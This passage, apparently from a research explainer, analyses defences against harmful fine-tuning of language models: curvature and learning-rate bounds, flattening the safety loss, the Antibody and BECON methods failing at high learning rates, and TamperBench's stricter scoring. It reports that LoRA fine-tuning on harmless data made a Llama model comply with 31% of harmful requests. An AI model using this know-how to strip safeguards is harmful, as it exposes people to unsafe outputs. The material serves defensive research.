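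Now suppose the attacker has to hide the harmful examples in a customer's dataset, and the combined loss has a curvature of 100 in some other direction. The learning rate then has to stay below 0.02. If the harmful gradient is the same as before, the attack still needs at least 55,000 steps. A plateau in the harmful loss can therefore delay the attack for a long time when another part of the training data limits the learning rate.

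Developers can also protect safeguards by flattening the safety loss around its minimum. If the loss is 100 times flatter, the weights can move ten times as far before the safeguards suffer the same damage. An attacker can cover that distance with a larger learning rate or more steps, but the longer move may also damage abilities that the attacker wants to keep.

The experiments are consistent with a limited delay. Antibody's harmful score stayed below 10% when Nguyen and colleagues increased training from 10 to 100 passes at the default learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but it rose sharply when they raised the rate to 10⁻⁴. They acknowledge that the method is not robust to large learning rates. BECON also lost most of its protection at high rates.

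TamperBench judges these defences more strictly, counting only attacks that leave the model's general ability mostly intact. This rule would probably exclude many of Guo and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs, since even 100 examples lowered one Llama model's MMLU score from 63% to 47%. Their LoRA runs are more worrying by this standard, because after 5,000 harmless examples the same model complied with 31% of harmful requests and had lost almost none of its general knowledge.
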